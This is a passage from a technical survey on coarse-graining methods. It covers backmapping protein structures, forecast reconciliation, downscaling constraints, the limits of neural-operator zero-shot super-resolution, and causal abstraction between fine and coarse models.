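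Other methods keep the bead positions fixed, so they pass the round-trip test automatically. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (2026) rebuilds each structure in two ways, with a neural network and with a library of known protein fragments, and flags the atomic detail as less reliable where the results disagree. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure the spread of possible structures. The network gives only one answer for each set of beads, and two methods can agree on one structure when many are possible.

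Hummerich, Bereau and Köthe (2025), in *Split-Flows*, measured both properties for chignolin. The coarse model keeps one atom for each of the protein's ten residues, so backmapping must supply the other 67 heavy atoms. The diversity score is the average difference between generated structures divided by their average difference from the real one. The real structure is a draw from the correct distribution, so a perfect generator should score about 1.

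| Method | Round-trip error (picometres) | Diversity | Energy error (kcal/mol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-back | 4.6 | 0.60 | 300 |
| TC-VAE | 5.0 | 0.02 | 5,900 |
| CG-back | 0.07 | 0.90 | 321 |
| Split-flows | 0.62 | 0.79 | 131 |

A carbon-carbon bond is about 150 picometres long, so all four round-trip errors are small. The methods differ much more in diversity and energy. TC-VAE has little diversity partly because it keeps each structure close to the previous one in time. Split-flows has the lowest energy error, but it was trained on chignolin, while Flow-back and CG-back were general models not trained on it. The Split-flows error is still about 180 times kT, so even its structures are far from the correct energy distribution.

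### Measuring what the coarse model loses

The split-flows method adds random numbers to the coarse coordinates until there are as many numbers as fine coordinates. For chignolin, this means adding 201 random numbers to the 30 bead coordinates. A network then learns a reversible transformation between this enlarged list and the atomic positions. Drawing new random numbers gives a new structure for the same beads. Because the transformation is reversible, it also gives the probability of each structure, from which Hummerich and colleagues calculate the information lost at a coarse state z:

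I(z) = average of ln[p(x|z) / u(x|z)],

where u treats all fine states that fit z as equally likely. Suppose the discarded detail is one of four orientations. If all four are equally likely, the loss is zero. If only one ever occurs, the loss is ln 4, or two bits. A high loss therefore doesn't mean that the detail is hard to recover, since in the second case z determines it completely. It means that the discarded detail had a definite pattern, which someone filling it in at random would miss.

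In one test, a small molecule with a water-attracting end and a water-repelling end moved through a membrane. The coarse description kept the molecule's depth and discarded its tilt. The loss was almost zero in open water, where the molecule could point in any direction, and highest at the edge of the membrane, where some tilts were much more likely than others. These values correlated at 0.99 with estimates made directly from the data. For the protein chignolin, the loss fell when its two strands separated, because the discarded atoms then interacted less and could move more freely. The chignolin result has weaker support because a direct estimate is impractical with so many discarded coordinates.

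### Forecasts for parts and totals

Forecasters face a similar problem when they predict a total and its parts separately. For example, a shop might forecast sales of 55 units in one town and 35 in another, which add up to 90, but separately forecast a total of 100. Forecast reconciliation adjusts the forecasts so that they add up. Unlike a hard constraint in downscaling, it can change the total as well as the parts.

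If the forecast errors are independent, each forecast should absorb a share of the gap in proportion to its error variance:

change = gap × its variance / sum of the variances.

With equal variances, each forecast moves by a third of the gap of 10, which gives 58.3, 38.3 and 96.7. If the variances are 4 for each part and 1 for the total, the parts rise by 4.4 and the total falls by 1.1, which gives 59.4, 39.4 and 98.9. If the total is known exactly, its variance is zero and the parts become 60 and 40. This adjustment is the same as adding a constant to each cell in downscaling. Scaling the parts instead would give 61.1 and 38.9, which amounts to assuming that a forecast's error variance grows in proportion to its size.

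Minimum-trace reconciliation extends this to any number of series and to errors that are related. Let the vector ŷ hold the original forecasts, let the matrix S add up the most detailed series to give all the others, and let W be the covariance matrix of the forecast errors. The reconciled forecasts are

ỹ = SGŷ, where G = (SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹.

*Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) explains that this choice minimises the sum of the error variances among all G for which SGS = S, a condition that leaves forecasts unchanged if they already add up. In the example, minimum-trace reconciliation reduces the sum from 9 (4 + 4 + 1) to 5.3. Equal weights reduce it to 6, but they raise the error variance of the forecast for the total, the most accurate of the three, from 1 to 1.33.

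These gains depend on unbiased original forecasts and a good estimate of W. According to *Rediscovering Bottom-Up* (2024), the reconciled forecasts are unbiased only if the original ones are, and W can be hard to estimate. *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Girolimetto and Di Fonzo, 2022) gives an example with 95 series for Australian gross domestic product and its components, where W has 4,560 distinct entries but the data cover only 134 quarters. Forecasters therefore often use equal weights, keep only the variances, or use shrinkage, which blends the full estimated matrix with the variances-only one.

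There is good evidence that reconciliation often improves accuracy, and *Forecast reconciliation a review* (2024) presents this as one of its main benefits. *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025) reports that in tests on Australian unemployment, every reconciliation method improved the forecasts at the shortest horizon, with shrinkage helping the most. But the benefit depends on whether the original forecasts contain different information. In *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026), reconciliation clearly improved separate monthly and annual forecasts but made very little difference for a model that already used both kinds of data together.

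### When the coarse value is wrong

A hard constraint forces the fine detail to agree with the coarse value even if that value is wrong. If the true mean rainfall is 12 mm, the generator's output averages 11 mm, and the coarse model gives 10 mm, then enforcing the coarse value doubles the error from 1 mm to 2 mm.

Harder and colleagues tested this using pairs of simulations run separately at different resolutions. For temperature forecasts around Lake George in New York, the coarse values differed from the averaged fine values by 0.68 (root mean square), and the softmax layer still improved accuracy slightly. For two runs of a Norwegian climate model, the difference was 2.48, and the network without a constraint did best on every score, although the constrained maps looked more realistic. They also warn that a constraint passes any bias in the coarse data on to the fine prediction.

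The coarse and fine data may not measure the same thing. In Sharma's study, the coarse data gave rainfall over land and sea for one hour, while the fine data gave rainfall over land only, for periods of 6 to 24 hours, with the sea set to zero. If a model learns to keep the sea dry, the correction moves the sea's share of the rain onto the land. The regional mean then matches the coarse input exactly, but the rainfall on land is wrong.

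Most downscaling tests avoid these problems by averaging the fine data to make the coarse input. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* does this for training so that errors in the coarse model don't obscure the quality of the downscaling. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but it favours hard constraints. Anyone planning to use a hard constraint should also test it on output from the coarse model that will supply the real inputs.

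If the coarse value is uncertain but unbiased, it can be weighted as in forecast reconciliation. For the four cells with a mean of 11 and a coarse value of 10, suppose the errors are independent, with variance 1 for the generator's mean and 3 for the coarse value. The mean should then move a quarter of the way toward the coarse value, to 10.75. *GCD* (2026) describes a way to generate fine states that need not fit the coarse input exactly, by combining the probability of each fine state with a measure of how well it fits that input. Any consistent bias in the coarse model has to be corrected first, because neither method removes it.

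## Using one trained model at several resolutions

Most of the neural networks described so far work on one grid, or between one fixed pair of grids. If a model worked on any grid, researchers could train it on coarse simulations, which take little computation, and then run it on finer grids when they needed more detail. Neural operators were developed partly for this purpose.

### Models that accept any grid

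An ordinary convolutional network ties its weights to the grid spacing. A filter three points wide covers 3/16 of the domain on a 16-point grid but only 3/128 on a 128-point grid, so the same weights perform a different calculation. A neural operator's weights instead define a map from one function to another, such as from a fluid's velocity field now to the field a second later. The grid only determines where the program samples these functions. *Neural Operator* (Kovachki, Li and colleagues, 2021) requires such a model to accept input values at any set of points and give output at any point. As the input grid becomes finer, the model must also converge to a single map between functions while its number of weights stays fixed.

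*Fourier Neural Operator for Parametric Partial Differential Equations* (Li, Kovachki and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known example, the Fourier neural operator (FNO). It treats a field as a sum of waves, each with a frequency equal to the number of cycles it completes across the domain. Each layer splits its input into waves, keeps the lowest frequencies (12 per direction in the paper's two-dimensional problems), multiplies them by learned weights and converts the result back to values on the grid. It then adds a learned transformation of the input at each point and applies a nonlinear activation function. A weight for frequency 5 applies to the wave with five cycles across the domain whether the grid has 16 points or 128, so the same weights can be used on different grids.

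The activation function can restore some of the high frequencies that the layer dropped. In one fluid problem, truncating the true solution to 20 frequencies gave an error of about 2%, while an FNO that kept only 12 had an error of at most 1%.

### The original claim

Li and colleagues trained an FNO on two-dimensional turbulent flow, using 64 × 64 points in space and 20 in time. They then ran it on a 256 × 256 × 80 grid, which has 64 times as many points. They called this zero-shot super-resolution, meaning prediction on a finer grid than any in the training data, without retraining. They illustrate the result with an example flow but give no separate error for it. Their graphs of constant error across resolutions come from models that were each trained and tested at a single resolution. They also state the condition that the data must resolve all the relevant information.

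Others soon reported similar results. *RecFNO* (2023) describes reconstructing the flow behind a cylinder at eight times the training resolution in each direction. *Emulating spatially extended systems using Fourier Neural Operator* (2026) still calls zero-shot super-resolution an "immediate consequence" of a model's ability to work on any grid. However, a model that accepts a finer grid can still be inaccurate on it.

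### How aliasing ties a model to its training grid

A grid with 16 points can represent frequencies only up to 8. If we sample a wave of frequency 11 at 16 points, the samples are the same as those of a wave of frequency 5, because 16 − 11 = 5. When a wave too fast for the grid looks like a slower one, this is called aliasing. On a grid with 32 points, the two waves have different samples.

Aliasing can also arise inside a network, even when the grid fully resolves the input. Suppose an activation function squares a wave of frequency 6:

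cos²(2π × 6x) = ½ + ½ cos(2π × 12x).

The new wave has frequency 12, which looks like frequency 4 on a 16-point grid. During training, later layers can learn to cancel this false wave. On a 32-point grid, the wave appears correctly at frequency 12, so the learned correction at frequency 4 adds an error.

In *Spectral Neural Operators*, Fanaskov and Oseledets (2022) measured this effect in an FNO trained to differentiate functions. They ran it on two grids, one twice as fine as the other, and found that the outputs at shared points differed by about 25% on average. This comparison tests the commuting diagram with the same weights at both levels and a coarse-graining map that keeps every second point. *GENERIC-FNO* (2026) proves a related result for its own architecture. If the fields contain only low enough frequencies, interpolating to a finer grid before or after running the model gives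 the same output, apart from aliasing errors.

Other parts of a network can depend on the grid too. *QuadNorm* (2026) identifies normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, as an overlooked source of this dependence. Most benchmarks don't reveal it because they test models only at the training resolution.

### Convergence and accuracy

Kovachki and colleagues' third requirement, that the output converges as the input grid becomes finer, is the core of discretization invariance. Subedi and Tewari (2026) point out in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?* that this convergence does not guarantee accuracy at output points that never appeared in training.

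For example, suppose a model always outputs the true solution plus the wave sin(16πx). On a 16-point training grid, with points at 0, 1/16, 2/16 and so on, the added wave is zero at every point, so the model appears perfect. On a 32-point grid, it is wrong by 1 at every new point. The model is still discretization invariant, because its output doesn't depend on the input grid.

### Changing the grid and the detail separately

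Moving to a finer grid usually increases both the sampling density of the data and the amount of fine detail they contain. In *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025) tested these changes separately. They trained FNOs on Darcy flow (fluid seeping through a porous material), Burgers' equation (a simple one-dimensional model of a fluid) and the Navier–Stokes equations for turbulent flow.

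In the first test, they removed all frequencies above a limit, which was 8 for Darcy flow, and changed only the number of grid points. An FNO trained on a 16 × 16 grid produced waves above frequency 8 on finer grids, although neither the training nor the test data contained any. In the second test, they kept the grid at 128 × 128 and changed the limit. Errors at high frequencies grew as the test data became less like the training data. They found the same two failures with the other equations.

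The second failure is unsurprising, because the training data contained no frequencies above 8. The first is more serious, because only the sampling of the fields had changed, without adding any new detail.

They then changed the grid and the detail together, as a user normally would. The table shows the mean squared error for Darcy flow, in units of 0.0001, averaged over three training runs.

| Training grid | Tested on 16 × 16 | 32 × 32 | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 |
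|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 × 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 × 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 × 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

On every test grid, the most accurate model is the one trained on that grid. Even the model trained on the finest grid does poorly on the coarsest, where its error is five times that of the model trained there. Sakarvadia and colleagues summarise the spread of losses across test grids as 1× for Darcy flow, 2× for Burgers' equation and 10× for Navier–Stokes. The Darcy figure seems too low, because each model's largest error in the table is roughly three to seven times its smallest.

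### Physics penalties and band-limited models

One proposed fix is to penalise violations of the governing equation during training. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that every penalty weight they tried made the predictions less accurate, and that larger weights reduced accuracy more. *Preconditioned Physics-Informed Neural Operator Training* (2026) describes a more effective way to train with the equation, but its models still lost accuracy at resolutions other than their 65 × 65 training grid, as did models trained on solutions.

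Another approach is to limit the frequencies a model handles. Convolutional neural operators and CROP (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Discretization-Invariance?*) convert each input to a fixed resolution, run the network at that resolution and convert the result back. When Sakarvadia and colleagues trained them on 16 × 16 Darcy data, both were accurate at low frequencies but failed to reproduce the detail above frequency 8. On Navier–Stokes data, where most of the energy is at low frequencies, both had lower average errors than the FNOs. They are therefore a reasonable choice for producing the large-scale flow on a finer grid when new detail isn't needed.

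### A dispute over the software

In *Fourier Neural Operators Explained*, Duruisseaux, Kossaifi and Anandkumar (2025) dispute Sakarvadia and colleagues' conclusions. (Anandkumar also co-authored the original FNO paper.) They attribute the most visible errors, stripes across the fine-grid predictions, to a software bug in the inverse Fourier transform on certain graphics processors. They also say the models kept slightly too many frequencies for the coarse training grid and lacked padding around the edges of the domain. After correcting all three problems, they trained an FNO on 16 × 16 Darcy data, and its predictions at 128 × 128 had no stripes. They acknowledge that errors at high frequencies remained.

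The stripes are therefore poor evidence against the FNO itself. The fault may also have inflated the Darcy errors in the table, since it occurred particularly on grids whose size is a power of two. But it probably doesn't explain all the errors. Sakarvadia and colleagues repeated the Darcy test on an ordinary processor, an Apple chip and four types of NVIDIA graphics processor, and the predictions went wrong above frequency 8 on all of them. Their Navier–Stokes model also produced false fine detail when they moved it from 255 to 510 points per side, and neither number is a power of two.

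Keeping fewer frequencies is recommended because it reduces aliasing, though it doesn't eliminate it. On a 16-point grid, squaring waves with frequencies below 4 gives frequencies below 8, which the grid can represent, but common activation functions create higher frequencies than squaring does. A network can also apply its activation function on a finer temporary grid and then filter out the new high frequencies. Sakarvadia and colleagues tried this, but their models still failed to transfer accurately between grids.

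### Training on several resolutions

Both sides recommend training on a mixture of resolutions. When Sakarvadia and colleagues combined data from two grids, the models generally improved on those grids but not consistently on others. Training on all four grids improved accuracy on all four, and the models remained competitive when most of the examples were coarse. The table compares training only on the finest grid with training on a mixture in which 90% of the examples came from the coarsest grid.

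| Equation | Data, finest grid only | Data, mixture | Training time, finest grid only | Training time, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | 0.54 GB | 0.02 GB | 0.33 hours | 0.05 hours |
| Burgers' equation | 0.34 GB | 0.005 GB | 6.03 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | 0.96 GB | 0.04 GB | 21.9 hours | 9.6 hours |

The savings are smaller than they would be with coarse data alone, because the mixture still requires some fine simulations. For Navier–Stokes, the researchers also had to process one example at a time during mixed training, with a lower learning rate. Subedi and Tewari note that a model trained on fine data is no longer doing zero-shot super-resolution.

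Duruisseaux and colleagues argue that researchers already used mixed-resolution training and that it builds on the strengths of neural operators rather than revealing a failure. Either way, the results with two grids suggest that a model needs separate testing at any resolution missing from its training mixture.

### Why more coarse data may not help

Subedi and Tewari prove that coarse outputs can leave the fine ones undetermined, however many training examples there are. In their construction, the input is a function v whose values lie between a and 1, where a is a positive constant. The output at point y is

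w(y) = s(y) × ∫₀¹ x v(x) dx,

where s(y) is +1 or −1 at each grid point. The signs never change, but the learner doesn't know them in advance. The learner sees the whole of v but sees w only on a coarse grid.

One example is enough to predict perfectly on that grid, because dividing w by the integral gives the sign at each point. But it reveals nothing about the signs in between, and further examples only repeat those already known. If the test grid has m times as many points, then for any learning method there is a set of signs for which the expected squared error is at least

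(a²/4)(1 − 1/m).

For instance, if a = 1, then v is 1 everywhere and the integral is ½. The output at each new point is either ½ or −½. If the signs were set by coin tosses, the best guess would be 0, with a squared error of ¼. When m = 4, three-quarters of the test points are new, so the average squared error is at least 0.1875. Since this is the average over all possible signs, at least one set of signs must give an error that large. The learner is given v everywhere, so a finer input grid wouldn't help.

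Subedi and Tewari trained an FNO on this problem with 128 points. Its relative error was 0.7% on the training grid, 96% on 256 points and 123% on 512. Always predicting zero would give an error of 100%. Real equations rarely produce random signs, but some produce shocks, where a value jumps suddenly. For Burgers' equation without viscosity, an FNO's error rose from 5.8% on 128 points to 16% on 256 and 20% on 512, with large errors near the shocks.

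### When transfer works

Transfer to a finer grid is possible if neither the true output nor the prediction can change much between neighbouring training points. Subedi and Tewari express this as Hölder continuity, which requires that

|w(y) − w(y′)| ≤ c |y − y′|^α

for every pair of points, where c is a constant and α is greater than 0 and at most 1. If both the true outputs and the predictions satisfy this on a uniform grid with N training points in each of d directions, then

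fine-grid error ≤ 2 × coarse-grid error + 8c²d^α / N^(2α).

The proof compares each new point with its nearest training point. The error at the new point can exceed the error at the training point by no more than the true output and the prediction change between the two. In one dimension with c = α = 1, the last term is 0.031 for 16 training points and 0.0005 for 128. This term depends on the training grid and doesn't grow as the test grid becomes finer.

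Solutions of many equations satisfy the condition, including those of Darcy flow under standard assumptions, but solutions with shocks don't, because their values jump over an arbitrarily short distance. An FNO's predictions are Hölder continuous under mild conditions, but c can be large if the network weights high frequencies heavily. The wave sin(16πx) from the earlier example has c of about 50 when α = 1, which makes the last term about 79 for 16 training points, far too large to be useful. This is another reason to limit the frequencies when training on a coarse grid.

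### Checking a model on a new grid

The positive and negative reports largely measure different things. In many flows, high frequencies contain so little energy that a model can get them badly wrong and still have a low average error. Many super-resolution tests also give the model a fine input, as Fanaskov and Oseledets point out, whereas generative downscaling has to produce fine detail from a coarse one.

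Some successes are also only relative to another model. *Resolution-Agnostic Neural Operators for Multi-Rate Sparse-View CT* (2025) reports that a model trained to produce 256 × 256 medical scans beat a convolutional network by 3 decibels at 512 × 512, or about half the mean squared error. This shows that the model transfers better than the convolutional network, but not that its fine detail is correct. Model rankings can also reverse between grids. *GAIA* (2026) describes a model that, on an elasticity problem, was less accurate than two competitors at the training resolution but more accurate on coarser sets of points.

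A useful first check is to keep the weights fixed, sample the same smooth input on several grids and compare the outputs where the grids overlap. The check requires no fine reference solutions, but it can't detect a model that is wrong in the same way on every grid. *Stability and Discretization Error of State Space Model Neural Operators* (2026) uses a similar method to separate discretization error from training error.

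Measuring accuracy requires some fine reference solutions. An overall average can hide errors at points between the training points or in particular frequency ranges, so the error should be reported separately for those points and for each range. A useful baseline is the model's coarse prediction interpolated onto the fine grid. If running the model on the fine grid is no more accurate than this baseline, the extra points don't improve the prediction. *Breaking Scale Anchoring* argues that a replacement for a numerical solver should become more accurate as the grid becomes finer, so constant error across grids is the wrong goal.

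The test inputs should cover the frequencies expected in use, including low ones. Fanaskov and Oseledets trained an FNO to integrate functions made of waves with frequencies from 15 to 25. Its error was 0.12 on similar functions but 1.0 on those with frequencies from 5 to 15. If the model will take its own predictions as inputs, the test should run for as many steps as the simulation will, because Sakarvadia and colleagues found that false fine detail built up over time. They also found that an FNO's error varied widely between processors, so the final test should use the same hardware and software as the real application.

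## Matching interventions between causal models

Blood carries most of its cholesterol in two forms, LDL and HDL. Suppose one diet raises a person's LDL by 20 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and another raises HDL by the same amount, so both take total cholesterol from 200 to 220. Suppose also, for illustration, that the risk of heart disease starts at 10%, and that each extra 10 mg/dL of LDL adds 1 percentage point while each extra 10 mg/dL of HDL removes 2. The LDL diet then raises the risk to 12%, while the HDL diet lowers it to 6%. The intervention do(total = 220) therefore has no definite effect on risk, because the result depends on which form of cholesterol changes.

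Rubenstein and colleagues use this case to explain why some experiments found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease and others found that it reduced it. Total cholesterol was the wrong coarse variable. With the numbers above, b = LDL − 2 × HDL would be valid, since any two diets that give b the same value also give the same risk.

### Exact transformations

For a coarse causal model to be an exact transformation of a fine one, Rubenstein and colleagues require a second map alongside C. This map, ω, takes each allowed fine intervention to a coarse one. For every allowed fine intervention i,

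C(fine distribution under do(i)) = coarse distribution under do(ω(i)),

where the left side is the distribution of coarse states that results from applying C to the fine ones. Total cholesterol fails this condition. Both diets correspond to do(total = 220), so the right side is a single distribution, but the left side gives a risk of 12% for one diet and 6% for the other.

The map ω must reach every coarse intervention, so that each has at least one physical counterpart. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one fine intervention only adds a step to another, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. For example, suppose one tank of water always holds one litre and a second holds a random amount. Emptying the second tank sets the total to one litre, and emptying both sets it to zero. In the fine model, emptying both tanks includes emptying the second. In the coarse model,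 however, do(total = 0) contradicts do(total = 1), so nobody could perform one on top of the other. Without the order requirement, a coarse model could also describe an undisturbed system as one that somebody had intervened on.

Exact transformations compose. If C₁ and ω₁ map a fine model to an intermediate one, and C₂ and ω₂ map the intermediate model to a coarse one, then applying C₂ to both sides of the first condition gives the condition for the transformation from the fine model to the coarse one. A modeller can therefore simplify in stages without returning to the original model each time.

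A transformation can also remove time. Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for linear systems that settle down, provided that the noise stays constant and each intervention holds its variables fixed throughout. Take the connected tanks described earlier, which keep 80% and 60% of their water and send 10% and 30% to each other, respectively. If each tank also gains one litre per step, their resting levels satisfy

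y₁ = (0.3y₂ + 1)/0.2 and y₂ = (0.1y₁ + 1)/0.4,

which gives 14 and 6 litres. Holding the second tank at 10 litres raises the first to 20, whether one simulates every step or just solves the first equation. Each tank's level appears in the other's equation, so the coarse model has a causal loop, although nothing in the fine model acts backwards in time.

### From exact transformations to constructive abstraction

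Beckers and Halpern (2019), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformations accept too many pairs of models. If the only allowed intervention is to do nothing and the noise can take only one value, each model has one possible outcome. A map can then send every state of one model to the other's only outcome, so a model of the weather and a model of a car engine could be exact transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformation rules this out by requiring a match for every distribution of the fine model's noise.

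The modeller can still choose ω in a way that hides a causal difference between two models. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in one model, while the two variables are independent in the other. Let the only allowed interventions be do(X₁ = x) in the first model and do(X₁ = x, X₂ = x) in the second. If ω pairs these interventions, each model is a uniform transformation of the other, although only one contains a causal link.

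To prevent this, a τ-abstraction (τ is their symbol for C) derives ω from the coarse-graining map. The modeller lists the fine states that a fine intervention leaves possible, applies C to them, and checks whether the results are exactly the coarse states that some coarse intervention leaves possible. Setting both tanks to five litres leaves only a total of ten, so it translates to do(total = 10). Setting just the first tank to five leaves every total from five upwards. No coarse intervention leaves exactly those totals, so this fine intervention has no translation and the modeller can't include it. Every coarse state must also come from some fine state under C, so that the coarse model adds no possibilities that the fine model lacks.

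Even then, a modeller can exclude interventions that would break the abstraction. In Beckers and Halpern's example, the fine variables are an object's mass, velocity and height, and the coarse variables are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass alone leaves every combination of the two energies possible, so it translates to no intervention on the coarse model. But doubling the mass of a moving object doubles both energies. The energy model is therefore a τ-abstraction only if the modeller forbids setting the mass by itself. Strong abstraction removes this freedom by including every fine intervention that has a translation and requiring every coarse intervention to have a fine counterpart.

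Constructive abstraction also requires each coarse variable to have its own group of fine variables, with no overlap between groups. Fine variables outside these groups can be ignored. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most useful notion of abstraction in practice, and researchers use it to match neural networks to algorithms through interchange interventions.

Even when the groups are separate, C can fail by merging the wrong values within a group. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) shows this with a version of the cholesterol case in which LDL and HDL are each either high (1) or low (0). The risk of heart disease is 90% if LDL is high and HDL is low, and 10% otherwise. The sum LDL + HDL equals 1 both when only LDL is high and when only HDL is high, so a model based on the sum would have to assign the same risk to both cases, although their risks are 90% and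 10%. The difference LDL − HDL works because it merges only the cases "both high" and "both low", which each have a 10% risk.

Their general rule is the abstract invariance condition. If two fine states share a coarse state, the fine equations must give results that also share a coarse state, whatever the noise. This applies the test for a closed description to every causal equation. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model can match the fine one on observations, interventions and counterfactuals exactly when the fine model, or an equivalent one, satisfies the condition. (A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened to the same individual under a different intervention.)

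### Approximate abstraction

Real systems rarely meet such conditions exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a model of El Niño that summarises maps of wind over the Pacific in one coarse variable and maps of sea temperature in another. One value of the temperature variable matched the usual definition of El Niño, but the coarse model's predictions were only approximately right.

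One way to measure the error is to compare the coarse-grained outcome of the fine model with the outcome of the coarse model, for each allowed intervention and each setting of the noise, and take the largest distance. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) uses the largest distance between these two outcomes.

Measuring error by the worst case can be too pessimistic. Beckers and colleagues point out that someone who sets a room to 70°F doesn't expect the heater to make one corner very hot and leave the rest freezing so that the average is 70°F. They therefore also define an average error, using an intervention distribution that gives the probability of each fine-grained way to carry out a coarse intervention. They also measure the probability that the error exceeds a chosen limit, which suits users who can tolerate small errors but not large ones.

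The choice of error measure can change which coarse model is best. Suppose that 90% of people who raise their total cholesterol to 220 do so through LDL, with a resulting risk of 12%, and the rest through HDL, with a risk of 6%. A coarse model that predicts 9% is wrong by 3 percentage points for everyone, so its worst-case and average errors are both 3. A model that predicts 12% has a worst-case error of 6 but an average error of 0.6. The second model is better on average as long as the mix of diets stays the same, but its average error would rise above 3 if a health campaign persuaded most people to choose the HDL diet.

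### How errors build up along a chain

When a modeller both approximates and abstracts, the order affects the bound on the total error. Beckers and colleagues prove that if the modeller abstracts exactly and then changes the coarse model's predictions by at most α, the total error is at most α. If the modeller first approximates the fine model to within α and then abstracts exactly, the bound is kα, where k is the most that C, the map from fine to coarse outcomes, magnifies the difference between the two fine models' outcomes. For example, suppose a simplified fine model overestimates each of 100 variables by 0.1. The coarse variable is then too high by 0.1 if it is their average, and by 10 if it is their sum.

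With some measures of error, small errors at each step in a chain of simplifications don't guarantee a small overall error. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, demonstrate this with two air conditioners that affect a room's temperature. One simplification removes the second unit's influence, and a further one removes the first unit's too. When both units are set to 100, the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the predicted temperatures are 0.22 and 0.39 for the two steps, but the divergence between the original and final models is 1.52, far more than the sum of 0.61. The original model gives a 39% chance of a temperature above the lowest reading, whereas the final model gives about 1% according to the paper's formulas, although the paper prints 0.01%. In other examples, each step's divergence can be arbitrarily small while the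 overall divergence is arbitrarily large.

Rischel and Weichwald instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance. If a fair coin toss determines which of two distributions to sample from, the distance between them is the square root of the mutual information between the toss and the sample. It is zero if the sample gives no information about the toss. A transformation's error is the largest such distance over all coarse interventions. In the air-conditioner example, the steps have errors of 0.20 and 0.22, and the whole chain has an error of 0.37.

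They prove that the total error never exceeds the sum of the errors at each step. The proof needs two properties of the distance between distributions: going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly, and applying the same map to two distributions never moves them farther apart. The same reasoning also covers error relative to the real system. If experiments have established how far a reference model is from the real system, a modeller can add a simplified model's distance from the reference model to bound the simplified model's error without new experiments.

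### Learning an abstraction from data

The definitions so far assess an existing coarse model. Methods for learning one from data differ in what they require. *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* (2023) minimises the worst-case error over interventions. Xia and Bareinboim train neural networks as the equations of the coarse model. The method D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues present in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) works without either causal model or any interventions.

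| Method | What the user supplies | What the method learns |
|---|---|---|
| *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions* | Both causal models in full | The map between their values |
| Xia and Bareinboim | Groups of variables and values, a coarse causal diagram, and data | The coarse model's equations |
| D'Acunto and colleagues | Undisturbed data from both levels and partial knowledge of the groups | A map from fine to coarse variables |

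Xia and Bareinboim explain why a causal diagram is necessary. In their example, patients can take two doses of a drug, and wealthy patients are more likely to take both. The drug helps only wealthy patients, who have better nutrition and medical care. Among people who choose to take both doses, 85.3% recover, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both.

Suppose a researcher merges the two doses into one variable, "treated", and drops wealth. A coarse model with only treatment and recovery can fit the observational data perfectly and still wrongly predict that treating everyone would cure 85.3% of them. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a coarse model that matches observations will almost never also match interventions unless further assumptions constrain it.

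A diagram showing that wealth affects both treatment and recovery supplies the missing assumption. With either dose, 90% of wealthy patients recover and 10% of the others do. Half the population is wealthy, so the average is 50%. The doses can be merged safely here, but wealth has to stay in the data. In general, the diagram determines which questions the available data can answer. Xia and Bareinboim's method only needs a diagram over the coarse variables, which is far easier to draw than one over every pixel of an image. A further version learns a representation of each variable, so the user doesn't have to specify which values to merge.

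D'Acunto and colleagues use their semantic embedding principle, which requires that embedding the coarse distribution in the fine space and then coarse-graining it return the original coarse distribution. They develop the method for linear maps and Gaussian data. The coarse variables are z = Vᵀx, where x are the fine variables and the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors. The method chooses V so that the predicted distribution of z matches the observed one. The fine and coarse datasets don't have to record the same events. The method performed well on synthetic data and on brain data, where anatomy already indicates which small regions belong to which lobe.

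However, a perfect match does not identify the right abstraction, as D'Acunto and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose LDL and HDL are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1 after rescaling, and the coarse variable has a variance of 2.5. Then (LDL + HDL)/√2 and (LDL − HDL)/√2 both fit exactly, and knowing that both kinds of cholesterol belong to the coarse variable doesn't help to choose between them. Data from the undisturbed system can therefore leave open how to combine LDL and HDL, the choice that caused the trouble with total cholesterol. Data on heart disease or a trial of the two diets could settle it.

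### Matching mechanisms as well as answers

Two models can give the same answers through different mechanisms. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) proposes mechanism-level abstraction, which strengthens constructive abstraction by also requiring a map that sends each coarse mechanism to a matching diagram of fine mechanisms. In the first cholesterol example, the coarse equation for how diet changes b would correspond to a diagram in which diet sets LDL and HDL. Applying C to the LDL and HDL values must give the same b as the coarse equation.

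This would let a modeller check a large coarse model one part at a time and replace a doubtful part with its fine counterpart while keeping the rest. It also requires knowing the mechanisms, which is harder than knowing the effects of interventions. According to the paper, one can usually refine a causal model that gives only probabilities into many different models with explicit equations and noise.

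### Particles, fields and moving groups

Constructive abstraction assumes that each coarse variable has its own fixed group of fine variables, which is not true for fluids. A fine description follows each particle, while a coarse one records the density in each region of space. Particles move between regions, so no region has a fixed set of them. If a box holds three particles and is divided into two halves, the number in each half depends on the positions of all three. The two numbers must also add up to three, so changing one changes the other.

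One reply is to accept a weaker abstraction. Beckers and Halpern describe an image of 100 × 100 black or white pixels, whose coarse variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Because the two halves share a quarter of the pixels, the counts can't differ by more than 2,500, so some pairs of values are impossible. The coarse model is still a τ-abstraction if interventions always set both counts together. For the fluid, the corresponding rule would be to set the densities of all regions at once.

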